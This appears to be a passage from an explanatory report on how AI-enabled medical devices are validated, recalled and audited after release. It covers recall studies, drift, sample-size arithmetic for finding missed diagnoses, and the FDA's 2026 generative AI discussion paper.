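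They also found that 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance. That figure overstates how early faults appear, because a device cleared in 2024 could only have had an early recall, and one device could account for many events. In the researchers' survival analysis, which deals with both problems, companies recalled 3.4% of devices in the first year and another 3.1% over the next two, so the yearly risk was roughly twice as high in the first year. One would expect this pattern if ordinary use quickly exposes faults that testing missed.

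Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them: 7.8% of devices without a clinical study (17 of 218), 2.6% of those with one (13 of 505), and 7.2% of those whose public documents left it unclear whether there was a study (13 of 180). On these raw figures, devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled as those with one, much as in Lee's analysis.

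Most of the difference disappeared after adjustment. For a typical radiology device that combined software with hardware and had no earlier safety reports, Ren and colleagues estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study (95% interval 1.6% to 16.8%) and 3.7% with one (1.2% to 12.7%). These intervals are wide and overlap heavily. Missing information about studies was one of the characteristics they associated with recalls, but the estimated 39% higher risk had an interval from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high.

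Hardware probably explains part of the disagreement. Companies had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of those that were software alone. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this. If half of the devices without a study included hardware, but only a fifth of those with one did, the recall rates would be 7.1% and 4.1% even if clinical studies made no difference. Hardware could explain all of Ren's raw gap only if about 57% of the devices without a study and 5% of those with one included it, which seems too extreme.

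Ren's adjustment may also have gone too far. The model adjusted for problems reported after release, such as clinicians using a device in ways its maker had not expected. Suppose a maker skips a study, clinicians misuse the device as a result, and the company recalls it. The missing study helped to cause the recall, but the model may attribute the recall to the misuse. The method also pulls weak effects towards zero to avoid mistaking noise for a finding. Lee's estimate is therefore probably too high, and Ren's could be too low.

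The two teams also classified the evidence differently. Lee and colleagues used the FDA's summaries to class validation as absent, retrospective or prospective, while Ren and colleagues kept unclear cases separate. Neither team could separate the effect of a study from the habits of the company that ran it. A careful company may both test on patients and write better software, so it would have fewer recalls even if its study found no faults.

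### Why recalls miss missed diagnoses

Even a perfect comparison of recalls would reveal little about how often patients are sent home with an undetected disease, because many recalls have other causes. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies attributed 42% of 162 recalls to software design and were still investigating 23%. Others came from device design and from manufacturing faults. A trial on patients would do little to prevent a fault such as a badly assembled component. Lee and colleagues attributed 109 of their 182 events to diagnostic or measurement errors, but the rest included delays, lost functions, and physical and biochemical hazards.

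A recall also depends on somebody noticing a fault. A patient whom a screening device wrongly clears has no reason to complain, and the doctor who finds her disease two years later may not connect it with the device. Even if someone does, one missed case doesn't prove a defect in a device labeled as missing 13 in 100. According to the FDA's 2022 summary, the earlier version of IDx-DR had never had a design-related recall. The device was performing as described, so there were no grounds for one.

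The number of recalls also depends on how many people are looking for faults. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee's sample but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press such companies to launch too early. Larger companies may also have more customers to notice faults and more staff to handle complaints. A maker that has measured its device's accuracy can more easily notice a decline and issue a recall, which would make validated devices look worse than they are. The recall count leaves out fixes that companies release as ordinary software updates.

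### Evidence on patients' health

Finding a disease helps a patient only if treatment follows, so a device's accuracy alone does not show whether patients did better. Abulibdeh and colleagues linked only 34 of 1,357 authorised AI devices to registered trials. Twelve of the devices had posted trial results, and three had trials whose main outcome was something like death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was accuracy or another stand-in for health. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three registered trials.

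The search relied heavily on trial numbers in the FDA's summaries, so it will have missed trials that makers or hospitals began after clearance. The true number is probably higher than three, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion. Retinal screening, one of the better-studied uses, has the same weakness. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that most of its evidence concerns diagnostic accuracy rather than patient outcomes.

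Accuracy can understate a device's value as well as overstate it. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a randomised trial, ACCESS, which found that autonomous AI raised the completion of eye screening among young people with diabetes to 100%. As a rough comparison, suppose half of 100 people with retinopathy visit a specialist, who finds 73% of the cases, or about 37 people. A device in the clinic that examines all 100 and finds 87% of the cases would identify 87 people. But those 87 still have to see a specialist for treatment. If only half of them go, about 44 get there, and most of the device's advantage is lost. Neither a study of accuracy nor a trial that measured only completed screenings would detect this loss.

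### A study of validation itself

None of this evidence directly shows that requiring validation prevents harm. A randomised trial of a device compares having the device with not having it. To learn whether validation helps, researchers would have to compare places that validate with places that do not.

A large health system could test whether local checks catch errors when it introduces a new screening device. Half of its clinics, chosen at random, would start using the device at once, relying on the maker's figures. The other half would first run it on their own patients without using the results in care, have specialists check those results, and then adjust the threshold, retrain the staff or refuse the device. Once every clinic had settled on how to screen, specialists who did not know which group a clinic belonged to would examine the patients, including everyone with a negative result.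 Clinics that refused the device would stay in the comparison, because leaving them out would hide both the errors they avoided and the cases they missed without it.

Such a trial would be large. If local validation cut the miss rate from 13% to 10%, researchers would need about 1,770 people with the disease in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a tenth of patients have the disease, that means screening about 35,000 people in total, and more after accounting for similarities among patients in the same clinic. Missed disease, confirmed by an independent examination, is a more practical outcome to measure than blindness. If one in 20 missed patients lost their sight, detecting the same improvement through cases of blindness would take about 800,000 screenings.

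A regulator could learn something more cheaply by requiring prospective studies for some types of device a year or two before others. Researchers would again examine people with negative results, then compare changes in missed disease between the types. The types would differ in other ways, so the answer would be less certain, but it would cover the behaviour of makers as well as clinics.

Either study should record what people did when a test went badly. Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results appeared.

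## Can checks after release find what design and testing missed?

Clinicians kept diagnosing sepsis in patients Epic's model had not flagged, so hospitals could measure how many cases it missed. A clinic that relies on an autonomous screening device usually has no separate diagnosis for the people the device clears. When the device flags a healthy person, a specialist examines her and records that she doesn't have the disease. But a person with the disease whom the device clears goes home without that examination, so nobody records the error. In the invented network that screened 10,000 people, specialists would discover most of the 900 false alarms within months, but the 100 missed patients would look the same in the records as the 8,100 healthy people the system cleared.

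Complaints and incident reports therefore push a maker to reduce false alarms. A specialist whose appointments fill up with healthy people will complain, and the maker can satisfy her by raising the threshold for referral. Complaints then fall, but the system misses more sick people. Recall counts have the same weakness.

Later checks can find some missed cases. Cancer screening programmes match negative results against cancer registries to find "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose between screenings. Someone then has to re-examine the original image to tell whether the first reader missed the cancer or it had not yet appeared. This works best when a disease soon causes symptoms and doctors register every case. With retinopathy, missed cases would often be found late or not at all.

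### Drift

A system can also get worse after release without any change to its software, which engineers call drift. This can happen when a clinic buys a different camera, a hospital starts to admit sicker patients, or a laboratory slows down and its results reach the software too late. According to 24x7, the American Hospital Association told the FDA that AI systems carry risks that may emerge only after deployment.

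Wrong all-clears can become more common even when the system is as good as ever at telling ill people from healthy ones. In the invented network, where 10% of people had the disease, 100 of the 8,200 people cleared were ill, or 1.2%. If the network starts serving a population in which 20% have the disease, the same system, still with 90% sensitivity, will clear 7,400 people, of whom 200, or 2.7%, are ill.

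The simplest way to look for drift is to watch the system's outputs, such as the share of patients it flags each month. But this share changes little when the system misses more patients who have the disease. In the original network, the system flags 18% of patients. If its sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, it flags 17%. With 1,000 patients a month, chance alone moves the figure by more than a point in about four months out of ten. A small rise in the disease, from 10% of patients to 11.4%, would hide the fall in sensitivity by keeping the flagged share at about 18%.

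### Auditing a random sample

The clinic can instead pick some of the people the device cleared, at random, and have a specialist examine them with a better test. If a share *p* of cleared people are ill, the chance that *n* examinations find none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives a convenient approximation, known as the rule of three:

highest plausible error rate = 3 / n

So an audit of 300 cases could find no errors even if the true error rate were about 1%. In the invented network, that rate would mean about 80 missed people.

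An auditor who wants to know whether the error rate has risen needs more cases. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number is roughly

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one. For a rise from 1% to 2%, this gives about 800. The auditor would expect 8 misses at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and could raise the alarm at 13.

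Eight hundred examinations are enough to detect a doubling, but that is a very large change. At 10% prevalence and 90% specificity, it means sensitivity has fallen from about 92% to 83%. To detect a fall from 92% to 90%, the auditor would have to examine about 11,100 cleared people, more than the network cleared in total.

The numbers are much worse for rare diseases, because nearly everyone the device clears is healthy whether or not it works. The table assumes each examination costs $100.

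| Ill people among those cleared | Error-free audits needed to rule out a higher rate | Audits needed to detect a doubling | Cost of detecting a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 800 | $80,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8,000 | $800,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 80,000 | $8 million |

The last row is roughly what a clinic would face with a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a device that misses a tenth of the cases.

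Auditors can find more misses with the same number of examinations by looking where misses are likely. Suppose 8,000 cleared people include 80 who are ill, and 64 of those are among the 800 people whose scores came closest to the threshold. Examining these 800 would find 64 misses, whereas a random 800 would contain about 8. But the other 16 had scores further from the threshold, where a new kind of fault may well appear first. A sensible audit would therefore also examine some people chosen at random.

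Another program can also choose which cases to check. In *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, researchers at one NHS trust ran algorithms over past scans and reports, and sent the disagreements to two lead radiologists. The confirmed rate of missed findings ran from 0.02% for rib fractures to 0.92% for emphysema, a form of lung damage. For rib fractures, only 5.6% of the flagged disagreements were real misses, so the radiologists reviewed about 18 flagged cases for each miss they confirmed. A random audit would need to review about 5,000 cases to find one. However, the method finds only misses that the second program can detect, and if both programs were trained on the same data, they may well miss the same patients.

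Pooling results from many clinics makes it easier to collect enough cases, but it can hide a fault at one clinic. Suppose 20 clinics each contribute 40 audited cases, and the error rate is 1% everywhere except at one clinic, where a bad camera raises it to 10%. The auditor would expect about 12 misses in total, just below the alarm threshold. Four of them would come from the clinic with the bad camera, which would look suspicious to anyone who broke the results down by site.

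All these figures hold only if the people in the sample turn up for a second appointment. Those who skip it probably skip other appointments too, so their missed disease is the least likely to be found in any other way.

### Normal chest X-rays and skin lesions

Oxipit, a company recently acquired by Sectra, sells software that reports normal chest X-rays by itself and removes them from the radiologist's worklist. Hardian Health, which has Oxipit as a client, says that a person regularly audits a sample of the outputs. It does not say how many X-rays the software has reported, how large the sample is, who checks it or how many misses the audits have found. A hospital would need all four facts to judge whether the arrangement is safe.

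A study of stored images gives some idea of what an audit might find. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner and colleagues, 2023) tested Oxipit's software on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals, with three chest radiologists supplying the correct answers. The software identified 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and missed 1 of 617 with critical findings. The hospitals' own radiology reports had identified only 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones.

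The software achieved a sensitivity above 99% by being very cautious. Even so, 10 of the 130 X-rays it cleared were abnormal, so an auditor who looked only at cleared X-rays would find something abnormal in nearly 8% of them. Most of these findings were not critical, and the hospital would have to decide in advance which ones count as errors.

A system this cautious saves radiologists little work. At this rate, a hospital that takes 20,000 such X-rays a year would clear about 1,700 automatically. If its radiologists audited 800 of those, they would still be reading almost half of the X-rays the software was supposed to handle for them. Auditing makes more economic sense across a large group of hospitals, provided that someone still checks the results at each site.

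More is public about DERM, software from the British company Skin Analytics that assesses skin lesions. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology for skin lesion assessment* (Thomas et al., 2023) describes its use in 14,500 patient cases at two NHS hospitals between July 2021 and October 2022. For the 8,571 lesions with a confirmed outcome, DERM's sensitivity for melanoma was between 95% and 100%, depending on the hospital and the version. For all skin cancers it was between 96.0% and 97.6%. The newer version classified 15–31% of cases as suitable for discharge. Several of the researchers worked for Skin Analytics.

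Dermatologists still reviewed the lesions that DERM judged suitable for discharge. Their review protected patients and supplied much of the information about how often DERM was wrong. A hospital that drops this review to save time loses both the protection and the information, unless it keeps part of the review as an audit. Hardian Health nevertheless presents Skin Analytics as an example to other makers, because Skin Analytics claims that clinicians can "rely" on its output without reviewing it.

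Buyers should also be careful with the share of cleared lesions that turn out to be harmless, a figure that makers like to quote, because it doesn't show what share of cancers the system missed. For example, if a system clears 5,000 of 10,000 lesions and 10 of those cleared are cancers, its maker can advertise that 99.8% of its all-clears are correct. That figure would be the same whether the 10,000 lesions included 200 cancers, of which the system found 95%, or 50, of which it found only 80%.

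### The FDA's discussion paper

In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked whether monitoring could replace some testing for devices that use generative AI, which produces open-ended text or images. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* presents the paper as a request for comments that changes no policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The trade outlet MedTech Dive reported that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that it counted as generative.

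The FDA suggests grading risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm follows if someone relies on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists some of the agency's examples. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, but advice on whether chest pain warrants a trip to the emergency department ranks high, even though it is only advice. Among systems that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

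A disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" does not lower the ranking. Software that patients use themselves may rank higher, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. Both rules also make sense for autonomous screening, since a patient who gets a negative result cannot check it. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA does not say how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing risk classes for devices.

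Since nobody can test every conversation a chatbot might have, the FDA proposes to examine such devices somewhat as doctors are examined. The maker would first put the finished device, not just the underlying model, through standard tests of knowledge, safety and communication. It would then confirm the results under realistic conditions. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the maker could do this by testing the device on past cases, running it silently in the background, or conducting a prospective study, which the agency would not always require.

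The comparison with doctors has a limit. A newly licensed doctor has spent years under supervision, and colleagues who later see the same patients will notice some of the doctor's mistakes. An autonomous device has passed the examination but has no such colleagues. The pass mark also matters. It would come from the device's design requirements, and Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA does not discuss how makers should set them.

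After release, the maker could repeat the standard tests, have independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watch for drift. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the supervision, while recognising that someone would have to evaluate those too. Repeating a fixed test reveals changes in the software but not in the patients. A clinician who reads a sample of conversations can see that a chatbot ignored a mention of chest pain, but would have to examine the patient to discover chest pain that the patient never mentioned.

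### Less certainty before release

The most contentious question in the paper is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring after release. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares device submissions, has argued since 2024 that it should. Innolitics says that a study before release measures one version in one population and can cost enough to bankrupt a company before it has sold anything, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted.

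That is true of failures that leave a trace. For misses, what matters is how many people the device wrongly clears before the audit has enough cases:

extra misses before detection = (audits needed ÷ share of cleared people audited) × rise in the error rate

If the true rate is 2% when everyone believed it was 1%, the auditor needs about 800 cases to detect the difference. A maker that audits 2% of cleared people reaches 800 cases after 40,000 all-clears, by which time the device has missed 400 more people than expected. If the maker audits 10%, the device has missed 80 more than expected by that point. A study of 800 cleared people before release would have been just as likely to reveal the fault, and a specialist would have examined every participant.

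Delaying release can also harm patients. Even the worse device would have found about 4,000 others with the disease while clearing those 40,000 people. If most of those 4,000 would otherwise have gone without an examination, a year's delay might do more harm than the fault. Relying on checks after release is therefore easier to defend when patients have no good alternative, and when the maker audits heavily at first and cuts back only as good results accumulate. Utah's plan to withdraw doctors from prescription renewals in stages follows this pattern, though its final sample is small.

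The FDA has so far been cautious about accepting monitoring after release in place of premarket review. In October 2025, petitioners asked it to exempt certain radiology AI from premarket review, arguing that it could already require monitoring instead, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency refused in April 2026, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limitations of monitoring after release. Lenz recalls that earlier FDA guidance also allowed later data to fill gaps in evidence, but that the agency has been reluctant to rely on this in practice. However, MedTech Dive describes a pilot, TEMPO, that lets companies collect real-world data without prior authorisation. One participant's AI voice agent delivers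 cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

### Who should do the monitoring

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The AMA called for oversight based on risk.

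The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses including device makers, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a device on them. It fears that the grid could in effect become a new classification system, and that abrupt boundaries would tempt makers to design around them. The Chamber would also replace general "competency" with tests of the particular tasks a device performs. This would help buyers, because a device can average well across many skills and still do poorly on the one that matters. The Chamber also objects to treating software as riskier merely because patients use it, and would instead consider the safeguards between the output and the clinical decision, including any human reviewer. By that standard, a device that sends people home without review should rank as high risk.

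The same groups had already disagreed over an earlier request for comments, which was about monitoring AI devices in general. MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after release, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies wanted no new requirements. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports the companies' view that existing controls are sufficient, which may be true, but only for devices that fail visibly.

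The American College of Radiology (ACR) put more of the work on hospitals, stressing acceptance testing at each site as well as continuous monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working but that "that's not always happening".

No single party can run a good audit. The hospital has to bring the patients back, while only the maker, or a registry, can combine data from enough hospitals to notice a small change. Neither the hospital nor the maker has much reason to look hard, because a maker that finds missed cases may face a recall and lawsuits, and a hospital may have to tell patients that it sent them home wrongly. A regulator could deal with this by fixing the sample size in advance, charging the maker for the audit and having outside clinicians grade the cases.

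### Who answers for an update

If an audit finds a fault, the maker will want to change the software. In the United States, it can get permission for changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will test each one, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release any update that fits it without a new submission. Covington notes that the first such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

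For a retinal device, a plan might allow retraining on new photographs as long as sensitivity on a reserved test set stays above 87% overall and above 80% in every ethnic group. If the plan lets the maker compare each update with the previous version instead of the original, small losses can add up, as they can when each new device is compared with its predicate. If the maker uses the same test set for every update, it will gradually tune the device to that set.

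Generative AI fits such plans poorly, because a maker cannot easily describe in advance what a new version of a general-purpose model will do. Many of these devices also run on a model that belongs to another company, which can change it without asking, so the maker may not control when updates happen. Innolitics suggests repeating a test every night to detect unannounced changes. The FDA has raised the idea of a voluntary file in which model developers would give it confidential details of their models, including what they promise about notice of updates, but it acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose.

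Even with such a file, Hall Render explains, the device's maker would remain responsible for showing that the finished product is safe. This is the right starting point because the maker chose to build on someone else's model and can insist on a fixed version or on notice of changes. If the model developer breaks such an agreement, the maker can recover its losses from the developer after paying the patient. A hospital that rewrites the device's instructions or blocks a safety update should itself be responsible for the result.

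The case is harder when the maker follows its plan exactly and the update still harms a group that the plan never required anyone to test. The FDA's approval should not excuse the maker, which wrote the plan and could have included the group. The maker's responsibility is easier to establish with a pre-agreed plan than with an ordinary update, because the plan records what the maker promised to check before anyone knew the outcome.

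An update also doesn't help the people whom the old version wrongly cleared. To find them, the maker or the clinic has to run the stored photographs through the new version and call back everyone whose result changes. In the invented network, lowering the threshold to raise sensitivity from 90% to 94% would mean recalling 490 people to find 40 who are ill. The clinic can do this only if it has kept the photographs, a record of which version read them and a way to reach the patients. Someone must also have agreed beforehand to pay for the appointments.
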